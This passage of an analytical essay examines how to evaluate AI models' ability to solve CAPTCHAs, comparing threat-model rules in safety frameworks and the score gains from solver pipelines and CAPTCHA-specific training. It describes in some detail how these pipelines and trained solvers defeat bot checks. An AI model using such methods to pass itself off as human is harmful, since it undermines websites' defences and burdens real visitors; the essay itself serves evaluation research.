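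Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators also need adequate time (the code's example is 20 working days for most risks) and enough engineering support to fix the software bugs and refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is. With these resources, they would catch cases like the small open model that scored zero on Click Order because it never submitted an answer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight AI companies with Appendix 3.2. It records measures that include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and results that count success within five attempts. So allowing several attempts is also accepted in elicitation for fields with more serious risks.

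OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, similarly calls for evaluations that approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", using "the best presently-available scaffolds". The stated aim is to reach the high end of what attackers could be expected to achieve. If OpenAI intends to release a model's weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could then do the same.

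OpenAI specifies the attackers in its two danger thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns "novice" actors with a basic technical background, and the upper one includes help to experts. A novice can use the best existing scaffold without having to build it, so testing with that scaffold fits the lower threshold if the scaffold is public. If only a few specialists have it, the test represents a more capable attacker than the threshold describes. The framework's hacking thresholds describe what the model can do and don't specify an attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, partly fills this gap. Its middle tier for hacking concerns a model that gives substantial new capability to "small organizations".

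Both OpenAI documents treat the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the framework gives no details of the evaluations, so outsiders cannot use it to check which scaffolds the company used. The wording may also change, since OpenAI was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

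Other guidance does not specify an attacker. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has developers try several agent scaffolds and read the transcripts for simple failures, so that they do not underestimate the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". This is closer to counting the strongest attack, but the attack must involve the model.

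These rules mainly guard against scores that are too low, which makes sense when the harm is a biological weapon. For a CAPTCHA, scores that are too high can also do harm. A service that overestimates attackers may switch to harder puzzles that burden real visitors at every login and drive some of them away.

Another of OpenAI's rules would probably keep CAPTCHA solving from counting as a danger in its own right. The company closely tracks a capability only if it enables something that was not possible "by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of about 2021. Human solving services were on sale long before then, so an AI model that solves CAPTCHAs adds little to what someone with a credit card could already buy. The ability adds much more to an AI agent acting without human help.

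### When the guess about the attacker is wrong

Evaluators can easily misjudge an attacker's skill if they still assume that only programmers would build a solver. Sivakorn and Gottlieb produced their reCAPTCHA pipeline with AI-assisted coding and gave Claude Sonnet 5 its instructions in plain English. They conclude that the skill needed to attack reCAPTCHA has fallen to near zero.

Their evidence doesn't quite show this. They tuned the instructions themselves, and a script they had prepared operated the browser on live pages. They also report no formal success rate for this version. A real novice would have to copy their work or get an AI assistant to reproduce it. Either is still easy enough to cast doubt on any threat model that assumes amateurs have only a bare model.

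One reply is that the other two views also rest on guesses about the attacker, but unstated ones. Counting the score from a minimal loop assumes an attacker who builds nothing, and counting the best score on record assumes one who will use anything. When the evaluator names the attacker, other people can at least dispute the choice. Naming the attacker before the test also makes it harder for the evaluator to choose a weak one afterwards to get a reassuring score.

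The guess about the attacker's skill affects the verdict only when weak attacks fail and strong ones might work. If a bare model already solves 40% of a site's puzzles, the CAPTCHA has failed by any of the traditional thresholds, whether or not attackers can build something better. The guess does matter for one of Wang and colleagues' extra tests, which asks the visitor to find shapes with a given number of holes. Seven models made 140 attempts, and all failed. This result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% even for the attacker they describe, and it is hardly evidence at all about an attacker with a detector trained on such shapes. It makes sense to test several attackers on puzzles like these and report where the verdict changes.

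Publication is a harder problem because it can suddenly change what an attacker is able to do. It took a research team to build Halligan, but the conference that published it also published an artifact appendix for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, the kind of document that helps others rerun a system. In the invented example, if people can download the $3,000 pipeline and set it up for $30, the break-even number drops from 50,000 successes to 500. The attack then makes sense for someone who wants a few hundred accounts, not only for a large operation.

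Researchers are aware of the risk. Sivakorn and Gottlieb released their labelled puzzles and the instructions for classifying pictures, but withheld the program that attacks live pages. Wang and colleagues likewise published their test software and data without any tools for attacking live services. Withholding such tools delays attackers, though perhaps by less now that a coding assistant can help rebuild them.

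Defenders of the view can reply that it already allows for attackers downloading tools, so a new public pipeline changes the score. That is true, but nobody knows in advance when the score will go out of date. How much this matters depends on who relies on the score. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, so it should assume that the pipelines experts have today will reach novices while people are still using the model. A website can assume a narrower range of tools, as long as it watches for new pipelines and can replace its puzzle when one appears.

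## How much of a score comes from the pipeline

The three views disagree first about whether a pipeline's share of a score can be separated from the model's. People who count only native capability need that separation to exclude the pipeline's share. People who start from a threat model need it to work out what an attacker gains for the effort of building a pipeline. It matters least to people who count the strongest attack, however it is built.

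### What a matched comparison holds fixed

Researchers have two main ways to measure how much the pipeline contributes to a score. To measure the effect of the pipeline as a whole, they use a *matched comparison*, in which they run the same backbone on the same puzzles with the same budget in two different scaffolds and attribute the difference in scores to the scaffold. To help locate the parts that matter, they use an *ablation*, in which they remove one component and see how far the score falls.

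In an invented comparison, a minimal loop and a pipeline with the same backbone attempt the same 200 puzzles:

| | Loop succeeds | Loop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline succeeds | 40 | 60 |
| Pipeline fails | 10 | 90 |

The pipeline solves 100 of the 200 puzzles (50%) and the loop solves 50 (25%), so the pipeline gain is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If each system had attempted its own random set of 200, the margin would be about 9 points, because one set might happen to be harder. Using the same set for both also makes it possible to identify the ten puzzles that the model solves in the loop but fails in the pipeline, which the two averages alone would not show.

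Giving two systems the same budget is harder than giving them the same puzzles. Sun and colleagues, for example, allow their CaptchaAgent 20 browser interactions per puzzle, but it may call the model many times before its first click, for the scene inventory, the enlarged crops and the altered copies. A browser agent that makes one model call per click could use the same number of interactions with far less computation.

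### CaptchaAgent against a general browser agent

Sun and colleagues compared CaptchaAgent with Browser Use, the general framework that Open CaptchaWorld relies on, using three backbones:

| Backbone | Browser Use | CaptchaAgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 46.3% | 21.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 46.8% | 21.8 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 45.8% | 25.8 points |

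The pipeline appears to roughly double the score of every backbone, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the two columns are probably based on very different numbers of puzzles.

Sun and colleagues write that they ran both agents themselves, under one protocol, on a benchmark of 225 puzzles. But their three Browser Use scores are identical to those Luo and colleagues published in 2025, and so are the three costs for model calls ($16.7, $18.1 and $18.7). A new run would be unlikely to match all three costs to the nearest ten cents, so these are most likely the older results. Luo and colleagues used only 20 puzzles per run, so scores of 25%, 25% and 20% would mean five, five and four puzzles solved. Luo and colleagues' list of the puzzle types each model solved gives the same counts for these three models, although the list and the score don't match for several others.

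Five successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 47%, and the top of that range matches the pipeline's rate. Pooling the three backbones gives 14 successes in 60, which suggests a narrower range of roughly 14% to 35% and a gain from the pipeline of 11 to 32 points. The pipeline almost certainly helped, but the samples are too small for the decimal places to be reliable.

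The pipeline's score of 46.8% cannot be the share of the 225 puzzles it solved, because 105 successes would be 46.7% and 106 would be 47.1%. It may be an average over the 20 puzzle types, which would give a type with few puzzles as much weight as a type with many.

The budgets are doubtful too. If Browser Use spent $16.7 on 20 puzzles and CaptchaAgent spent $15.3 on 225, Browser Use cost about 84 cents per puzzle and CaptchaAgent about 7. That difference would be surprising, because CaptchaAgent makes several model calls before it clicks. Either the two budgets cover different things or one of the puzzle counts is wrong, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

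Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each configuration only once and that all three backbones date from the first half of 2025, so they call for tests on newer models.

On the puzzles that Deng and colleagues assembled for Oedipus, Oedipus averages 62.7% with GPT-4o and 73.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. CaptchaAgent averages 75.0% and 83.0% with the same models. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude inside Oedipus therefore adds about 11 points, about as much as the 12 points gained by keeping GPT-4o and replacing Oedipus with CaptchaAgent.

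This test compares two pipelines, so it can't show how much either adds to a bare model. The rows aren't directly comparable here either, because they come from different samples. CaptchaAgent attempted five puzzles from each of four groups, five times each, so each attempt is worth four percentage points of its group's score. Oedipus's 37.2% on rotation puzzles isn't a multiple of four, so it can't come from 25 attempts. Sun and colleagues took that figure from an earlier evaluation of Oedipus instead of running the solver on their own sample.

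### Taking CaptchaAgent apart

The ablation avoids the problem of borrowed scores, because it compares versions of CaptchaAgent with one another. Sun and colleagues removed one component at a time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the backbone:

| Version | Pass@1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8% | |
| Without enlarged crops | 36.8% | 10.0 points |
| Without altered copies | 34.8% | 12.0 points |
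| Without the scene inventory | 29.2% | 17.6 points |

Removing the inventory lowers the score the most, by 17.6 points, leaving the system only about four points above the 25.0% listed for Browser Use. If each version attempted all 225 puzzles, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 9 points. The inventory drop is well outside that margin. The other two drops are only just outside it, and which of them is larger could easily be due to chance.

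The three drops in the last column add up to 39.6 points, nearly twice the 21.8 points by which the full system beats Browser Use, so they can't be read as each component's share of the gain. The sum is too large because the components depend on one another. The crop stage can move a click only to an object already in the inventory, so removing the inventory also severely limits the crop stage, and some of the same points are counted in both drops.

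An ablation of this kind measures what a system loses when a part is removed. Measuring what that part would add to a bare model requires testing other versions of the system. Three components that can each be on or off make 2³ = 8 versions, and Sun and colleagues tested four. They did not test the version with all three switched off. It would have been the best baseline for the whole project, since it would share the full system's browser software, action format and page data and lack only the parts under test.

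Sun and colleagues have not tested whether the altered copies help more than the same number of unaltered attempts would. They ran the models at a *temperature* of 1.0, which lets a model answer the same input differently each time, so repeated attempts at the original could also have produced different answers to vote on. If the full system solves the original and four altered copies, a fair control would solve the original five times and take the most common answer. The alterations would be unnecessary if this control scored near 46.8%, but would account for the improvement if it scored near 34.8%.

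### A pipeline that nearly levels two models

At Columbia University, Song and colleagues tested two backbones both alone and inside their CAPTCHA-X agent, which makes it possible to compare what the same pipeline does for a weak solver and a strong one. Their benchmark contains 1,839 puzzles of seven types taken from real websites. Averaging their scores over the seven types gives:

| | OpenAI's o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gap between models |
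|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 11.9% | 66.8% | 55 points |
| In the pipeline | 78.4% | 83.6% | 5 points |
| Gain | 67 points | 17 points | |

(Song and colleagues give 83.9% as the average for their best version, but the seven scores they list average 83.6%.)

Without the pipeline, Gemini solves more than five times as many puzzles as o3. With it, the two are almost level, and most of the remaining gap comes from Gobang, the line-of-five puzzle, where o3 scores 39.0% and Gemini 67.4%. On the other six types, o3 averages 85.0% and Gemini 86.3%.

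A minimal loop that showed the model where its clicks landed might have recovered part of the 67 points without any CAPTCHA engineering. "Alone" here means that the model saw the picture, reasoned in writing and gave click coordinates without seeing where its clicks landed. This seems to have hurt o3 in particular. On three of the seven types, its clicks were on average more than 100 pixels from the centre of the target. o3 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test, but beat it by 40.0% to 25.0% on Open CaptchaWorld, where models could see the results of their clicks. The puzzles were different, but the reversal suggests that o3's 11.9% largely reflects trouble with giving coordinates in one go.

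The pipeline's apparent contribution also depends on the wording of the baseline prompt, so putting less effort into the baseline can make a pipeline look better. When Song and colleagues did not ask the models to reason first, o3 averaged 5.8% and Gemini 59.9%. Against those baselines, the pipeline would appear to add 73 and 24 points, respectively.

It is also unclear whether the o3 version uses only o3. Song and colleagues describe what each stage does but not which model performs it. If Gemini located the objects in both versions, it might account for part of the o3 version's score. Nothing they write indicates this, and they present the pipeline as relying on the backbone's own reasoning. But o3 rose from 7.0% to 79.0% on a set of spatial puzzles without a grid, where copying the board into letters cannot help. Listing the model used for each call would settle whether the o3 version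 used any other model.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose the Columbia figures are right, and consider the whole rise from o3 alone (11.9%) to Gemini in the pipeline (83.6%). It is about 72 points. The share that belongs to the better model depends on which change comes first:

| Order of changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to Gemini, then add the pipeline | 55 points | 17 points |
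| Add the pipeline, then switch to Gemini | 5 points | 67 points |
| Average of the two orders | 30 points | 42 points |

Both orders are arithmetically correct. They give such different results because the gains from the better model and the pipeline largely overlap. Starting from o3 alone, switching to Gemini adds 55 points and adding the pipeline adds 67, which would total 122 if the gains were independent. Making both changes adds only 72, so either change alone would have supplied the same 50 of those points.

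Averaging the two orders divides the overlap equally, giving the model 55 − 25 = 30 points and the pipeline 67 − 25 = 42. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*, a rule for sharing out what several participants earn together. It is even-handed, and the shares always add up to the total. But it doesn't predict what anyone will observe, because adding the pipeline gains 67 points for a person with o3 and 17 for a person with Gemini.

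The split also depends on which two models the evaluator compares. CaptchaAgent's published scores rise 26.8 points, from 20.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Browser Use to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pipeline. The same averaging attributes 3 points to the model and 23.8 to the pipeline, so the model's share is 11%, compared with 42% in the Columbia example. The share is small because Claude and Gemini scored nearly the same to begin with, so it doesn't show that CaptchaAgent relies less on its backbone.

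A statement such as "60% of the score comes from the pipeline" is therefore meaningless without the backbone, the baseline and the order. Evaluators can instead report the gain for a particular backbone, which is more useful for most purposes anyway. For an attacker who has o3 and is deciding whether to build the pipeline, the relevant figure is the 67-point gain. An attacker who already has the pipeline can choose the cheaper of the two models and lose about five points.

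The figures weaken the view that only native capability should count. An evaluator who saw only the first row would rank o3 far below Gemini as a danger to websites. That ranking would be right for attackers who make a single call, but almost useless for attackers who have the pipeline. An evaluator who saw only the second row would wrongly conclude that the two models are about equally good at CAPTCHAs.

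### How much scaffolds matter on other tasks

Comparisons on CAPTCHAs are few and flawed, so it helps to look at better-controlled ones elsewhere. GAIA is a set of questions for general AI assistants that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions, with three attempts at each, and registered the predictions in advance. *ReAct* is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater who can send the answer back. The third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. On the 86 harder questions, the share of correct answers was:

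| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus's score varies by 28 points between its worst and best scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varies by only 6. Opus scores 21 points below GPT-5.5 in ReAct but 6 points above it with a planner and a rater. Testing the two models in different scaffolds could therefore have put either one ahead.

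The table's 28-point range for Opus leaves out attempts that ended because of a software fault affecting only Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the range shrinks to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used an interactive web browser, while the other two used a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools.

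Only the second and third scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores on those two differ by about one point. Much of its apparent gain from structure may therefore come from tools. Structure still matters for some models. Having to commit to a plan lowers Haiku's score by 26 points and raises Gemini's by 11.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's strongest model varied slightly more across scaffolds than its weakest, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. In the Columbia data, the weaker solver gained far more from scaffolding, so scaffolds don't seem to help weak models more as a general rule. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, and a separate planning step may help less when a model already plans before it answers.

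The structured scaffolds beat ReAct with fewer tool calls and less text. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the scaffold with a rater and 6.4 for the one with a fixed plan. Equal budgets would therefore not have favoured ReAct, though they might well favour the baseline in CaptchaAgent's case.

A much larger experiment found that scaffolds had small effects on average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) reports 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which test for bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the average by less than one point compared with asking the model directly. A third scaffold, *map-reduce*, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts for separate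 workers and merges their answers. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

The exception arose because map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the workers answered an open question and a final call turned their answers into a choice. In a separate test, Gringras gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers. The models then got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items right, exactly as many as without a scaffold. This result is a reason to take the missing control for CaptchaAgent seriously, but it doesn't show how that control would turn out.

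The small average also hides large effects that cancel out. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. So a scaffold can matter a great deal for one model on one test even when the overall share is 0.5%. These benchmarks also test what a model will say, mostly in a single answer. A CAPTCHA solver has to locate things and act on them precisely, which gives a scaffold far more opportunities to help or interfere.

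Scaffold choice mattered little in one comparison on long tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares METR's default scaffolds with two commercial coding agents. One of METR's scaffolds is a plain ReAct loop, and the other adds an advisor before each action. The comparison uses a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Code did not outperform the default scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, and neither did OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.

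This is good evidence that a company's specialised agent doesn't necessarily beat a simple loop, but all of these scaffolds are general. They give the model a computer and let it decide how to do the task. Unlike a CAPTCHA pipeline, none of them contains the solution to a particular kind of problem. METR's side of the comparison took effort too, since according to Starace it had earlier spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. The measurements are also imprecise, so a modest advantage for either commercial agent could have gone unnoticed. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter who appears to speak for METR agrees that its confidence intervals are large.

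In these studies, scaffolds made a large difference when they changed what the model saw, as map-reduce did by dropping the options, or possibly what it could use, as with the tools on GAIA. They made little difference otherwise. CAPTCHA pipelines change both. They crop and enlarge the picture, attach lists of objects and turn a vague position into a numbered choice. METR's result therefore doesn't show that pipelines add little to CAPTCHA scores.

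Public leaderboards cannot replace controlled comparisons. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which collects results for combinations of models and agents, to estimate how much scaffolds contribute. They call their estimate a first pass and say the data are too coarse to separate one scaffold component from another.

### An experiment that would settle it for one system

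The missing experiment for a pipeline like CaptchaAgent is simple and inexpensive. It would run all eight versions of the system, from every component on to every component off, with each of two backbones, one of them recent. It would also run a published minimal loop as one control. A second control would repeat that loop on each puzzle until it had used as many tokens as the full pipeline, then choose an answer by vote. The vote has to happen before anything is sent to the page, because otherwise the repeated loop would get several attempts at the CAPTCHA and the pipeline only one.

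This makes ten set-ups for each backbone, or 20 in all. Running each set-up three times to measure chance variation would mean 60 runs of the benchmark. If CaptchaAgent's reported bill of about $16 covers all 225 puzzles, the model calls would cost around $1,000, though a recent backbone might cost more.

The number of puzzles matters more than the number of runs, because repeating the same 225 puzzles cannot show how the system does on others. If two set-ups disagree on 30% of puzzles, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 7 points with 225 puzzles and about 5 with 460. Every set-up should be tested on the same puzzles, and the published results should include each puzzle's outcome, the number of calls and the model used for each call. Other people could then rebuild tables like the invented one with 200 puzzles and check whether the compared rows match.

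A system with six components would have 64 versions, which may be too many to test. Its developers could instead test 14: the full system, the bare one, six versions with one component removed from the full system, and six with one component added to the bare system. If adding the inventory raises the bare system's score by 17 points and removing it lowers the full system's score by 17, its contribution probably depends little on the other components. If adding it raises the score by only 2 points but removing it lowers the score by 17, the inventory is useful mainly because the other components use it, and a table can't accurately give it a separate share of the score.

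The repeated loop would best settle the disagreement between the views. If it matched the pipeline's score, anyone with the same model and a larger budget could get that score without knowing anything about CAPTCHAs, and the designers would deserve little credit. If it stayed near the single-attempt score while the pipeline scored higher with both backbones, the gain would come from the engineering. If the pipeline scored higher only with the older backbone, it would be making up for an ability that the older model lacks and the newer one has.

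## Whether pipeline gains carry over to new puzzles and outlast the next model

A pipeline's score shows early what models will soon do alone if the pipeline supplies an ability that the current model lacks but the next one will have. The score overstates the danger to websites in general if the pipeline fits its test puzzles so closely that it fails on others. People who count only what a model can do without a pipeline have a good case if pipeline gains vanish on new puzzles. But they still have a reason to watch pipelines if the next model reaches the same scores unaided.

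A puzzle can be new to a solver in several ways. A solver may handle every new puzzle from one company's slider but fail on another company's, or handle all sliders but fail on rotation puzzles. Qi and colleagues report, for example, that solvers built on detectors for particular templates fail on novel layouts.

### Halligan in its developers' hands

The best evidence comes from Halligan, because two other teams have rerun it. On its developers' benchmark, it solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles (60.7%) across 26 types. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that it did this without worked examples or any training.

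In the field study at 2Captcha, Halligan worked for 30 days on puzzles its developers had not picked and solved 70.6% of them. It met 26 types there too, and *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* counts 17 of them as belonging to services outside the benchmark. (That count includes Amazon's puzzles, although the benchmark has one Amazon type, so it may be slightly too high.)

Halligan's higher score in the field may reflect the mix of puzzles rather than better performance on unfamiliar ones. The benchmark weights every type equally, whereas the field result depends on what 2Captcha's customers happened to send, so one common, easy type could have raised the average a lot. Still, a solver that worked only on its own benchmark could hardly have reached 70.6%. Halligan's design helps explain its field performance, since the backbone writes a new program for each type and nobody has to prepare the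 system for a new puzzle by hand.

Changes to the picture lowered Halligan's success rate more. According to Salman and Bicakci, its developers measured drops of 15 to 50 percentage points when they added visual noise or distractions such as advertising banners.

### Two reruns with different answers

Chen and colleagues ran the published version of Halligan on its original 26 types and on seven types of their own. They also ran two newer models on the same types. These models worked as general agents, looking at screenshots and choosing actions without any CAPTCHA tools. The first column below shows the average of the scores they list for each of the 26 types.

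| | Original 26 types | Seven new types |
|---|---|---|
| Halligan, developers' own run | 60.7% | |
| Halligan, rerun | 38.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4 as a general agent | 41.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as a general agent | 46.3% | 59.9% |

Both general agents scored about 14 to 16 points higher on the new set than on the old one, but Halligan scored 14 points lower. A step limit cannot explain Halligan's drop, because it had none, while the general agents were limited to five steps per puzzle, or eight for the two longest types. On this evidence, much of what the pipeline could do on its own benchmark did not carry over to the new puzzles.

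But Chen and colleagues' seven new puzzle types include distorted text, a slider and a grid of nine photographs, all of which closely resemble types among the original 26. Halligan solved 64% of the photo grids, far more than GPT-5.4 (29%) or Gemini 3 Flash (11%). It solved only 2% of the sliders, although a program that tries each position of the handle and compares the pictures should work well on them.

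Changes in page layout may explain the low scores on the new set. Chen and colleagues' software changes the spacing, fonts, colours and even the way to submit an answer each time it shows a puzzle. Halligan reuses each program, so one that works on the first page might fail on the next. These changes don't explain the fall from 60.7% to 38.7% on the old set.

A change in the underlying model could have lowered both. Halligan's developers used GPT-4o to judge possible answers, but Chen and colleagues do not name the model that Halligan called in their rerun. Companies update and retire the models they offer online, so the rerun may have used a different one. That model might write worse programs or compare pictures less well, even if it were better at most other things.

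Halligan does not seem to have weakened on every type of puzzle, though. Salman and Bicakci give its original score on reCAPTCHA as 68%, and it scored 61% in the rerun, a difference that could be due to chance. The rerun's scores also fall into two groups: Halligan solved 16% or less on 11 of the 26 types, averaging 6.5%, and averaged 62% on the other 15. This split would be expected if some of its programs had failed, since a faulty program spoils nearly every puzzle of its type, but also if some types had always been too hard for Halligan. Sorting the failures by cause, as the developers did in their own experiment, would show whether the programs broke or the backbone misread the pictures.

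The second rerun went much better. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *COGNITION*, tested Halligan on eight types of puzzle after making what they call necessary adaptations to fit it to their simulator. Halligan averaged 54.7%, not far below its original score. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of six commercial models tested without a pipeline, averaged 47.4%. The team's own reconstruction of Oedipus, whose code is not public, averaged 51.9%.

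Halligan solved 41.5% of the slider puzzles in this set, compared with 2% of those in Chen and colleagues' set. The sliders differ, so the adaptations may not be the whole reason. Still, how well a pipeline carries over seems to depend partly on how much work goes into adapting it. An evaluator who runs published code unchanged measures what an attacker could do without adapting it, but an attacker who wanted to get past a particular website would presumably spend an afternoon making changes.

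### Where later models caught up

Whether later models have caught up with Halligan depends on which of its scores they have to beat. On the 26 types, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both beat its rerun score of 38.7%, but neither reaches its original 60.7%. The rerun has the advantage that one team tested everything, though something in it may have been broken.

The averages also conceal how different the solvers are. In the rerun, Halligan beats both general agents on nine types and loses to both on thirteen:

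| Puzzle | Halligan, rerun | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, rotation | 79% | 16% | 31% |
| GeeTest, "iconcrush" | 70% | 1% | 33% |
| Yandex, kaleidoscope | 47% | 7% | 9% |
| GeeTest, Gobang (line of five) | 36% | 0% | 22% |
| GeeTest, icons | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| hCaptcha | 2% | 70% | 67% |

Scores vary so much across puzzle types that a different choice of types could change the winner. If these 26 types are a sample of the puzzles that websites might use, Gemini 3 Flash's 7.6-point lead over Halligan has a margin of error of about 12 points.

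In the puzzles where Halligan stays ahead, the answer is one of a limited number of states, such as the possible angles of a picture or the possible moves on a board, and Halligan's code can try them all. A general agent has to estimate the angle or plan the move itself. This difference is a plausible explanation for Halligan's lead, although Chen and colleagues did not test it.

An attacker can use different solvers for different puzzle types. Picking the better of the two general agents for each type would give an average of 51.6%, and adding Halligan to the choice raises it to 58.5%. Both figures slightly overstate an attacker's success, because they pick the best solver after seeing the scores. Halligan, the older pipeline, still adds about seven points to what the two newer models can do, and more than three quarters of that gain comes from the first four puzzles in the table. Models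 released since then may have closed some of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63% of HLL's line-of-five puzzles, which suggests that general agents can handle some board puzzles.

The best evidence that pipelines can give early warning comes from "Bingo", the cell-swapping puzzle. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 solved one in Claude Cowork, a general framework. The model took a screenshot, wrote out the board row by row as text, listed the swaps that the rules allowed, found one that completed a row, and clicked the two cells. The Columbia team behind the CAPTCHA-X agent had built much the same procedure into a pipeline in 2025. Within months, a stronger model followed it without a CAPTCHA pipeline. Newer models have similarly made some multistage toolkits for other hacking attacks unnecessary.

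Bingo and the rerun are consistent with some parts of a pipeline giving longer-lasting gains than others, though one puzzle is not enough to establish a rule. A later model may well learn to write things down and check them without a pipeline stage that makes it do so. The advantage may last longer when ordinary code tries every possible state, at least until the agent can write and run such code on its own.

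### Moving the skill into the model

Training can teach a model to do by itself what a pipeline does. Chen and colleagues built software that generates endless puzzles of their seven types and records the correct answer to each. They gave a large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each puzzle with its answer and had it write the reasoning of someone who did not know the answer. Automatic checks looked for reasoning that gave the answer away. This produced about 150,000 *solution traces*, each containing a piece of reasoning and the clicks, drags or typing that follow from it.

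Chen and colleagues made another 10,000 traces from mistakes. When a smaller model failed a puzzle, the large model was given the attempt and the correct answer, and wrote out how to notice and fix the error. In one example, the smaller model had misread the distorted letters "NYHM" as "WYHM". In the trace, the large model explains that the first letter was wrong and enters the word again. The researchers then trained several versions of Qwen3-VL on both sets of traces, along with about 73,000 examples of ordinary computer tasks to keep the models from forgetting how to do them.

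The trained models are called ReCAP. The strongest, based on Qwen3-VL-32B, improved from 39.3% to 84.2% on new puzzles of the seven types. It averaged fewer than 1.5 model calls per solved puzzle, while Halligan needs at least three to five.

To see which traces mattered, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller version without some of them. Its score fell from 71.9% to 66.4% without the written reasoning and to 62.9% without the corrections. On sliders alone, leaving out the corrections lowered the score by 22 points. Oddly, a version trained on half of the CAPTCHA data also scored 62.9%, with the same average number of steps. If the two results come from the same model, the drop may be due more to the amount of data than to the missing corrections.

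Trained skills have the same weakness as pipelines. The 32B model gained 45 points on puzzles from the generator used to train it. On Halligan's 26 types, which come from real providers and played no part in the training, its average rose 11 points, from 31.3% to 42.7%, so only about a quarter of the improvement carried over. Most of that gain came on puzzles close to what the model had practised. Its score rose from 16% to 80% on GeeTest's slider and from 36% to 74% on reCAPTCHA. It stayed at 3% or less on Gobang and the kaleidoscope, and fell from 73% to 54% on one puzzle about square icons.

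Using a bigger model did not improve results on the real puzzles. The 8B version, about a quarter of the size, scored six points lower on the seven training types but had the same average on the 26 real types.

How a model learns may matter more. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained CaptchaMind, a solver based on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate worked solutions to 8,000 generated puzzles. It then trained on another 8,000 using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. CaptchaMind earned rewards for solving the puzzle and, on puzzles with several steps, for each correct step. On the two hardest types, it also had to draw boxes around the relevant parts of the picture, earning a reward if it found at least half of them.

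| | After imitation only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh puzzles of the eight training types | 68.1% | 82.9% |
| 151 similar puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld | 29.8% | 66.2% |

A solver trained only by imitation lost more than half its score on similar puzzles from another group's benchmark. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 51.0% without such training. The loss was much smaller after the second training stage. CaptchaMind also solved 71 of 100 puzzles that Wang, Liu and colleagues had captured from live websites.

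Wang, Liu and colleagues credit the rewards given for marking the right parts of the picture. They may be right, but the full model was also trained on twice as many puzzles, and they did not test the version without those rewards on Open CaptchaWorld. All 151 puzzles belong to types that CaptchaMind was trained on, so they test a change of style, not of task. The researchers mention a version trained without one of the eight types, which would have been a better test, but they give no score for it.

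### Whether a trained skill is native

ReCAP and CaptchaMind work in a simple loop, and all the preparation is inside the model. So far, whether to call the skill native has depended on what the label is for. The transfer results allow a more practical test, which is how far the skill extends beyond the training puzzles. Reporting ReCAP's 84.2% as native capability would mislead readers about how it performs on the puzzles actually used on the web. Reporting the 42.7% would mislead them much less, even though the same training produced both scores.

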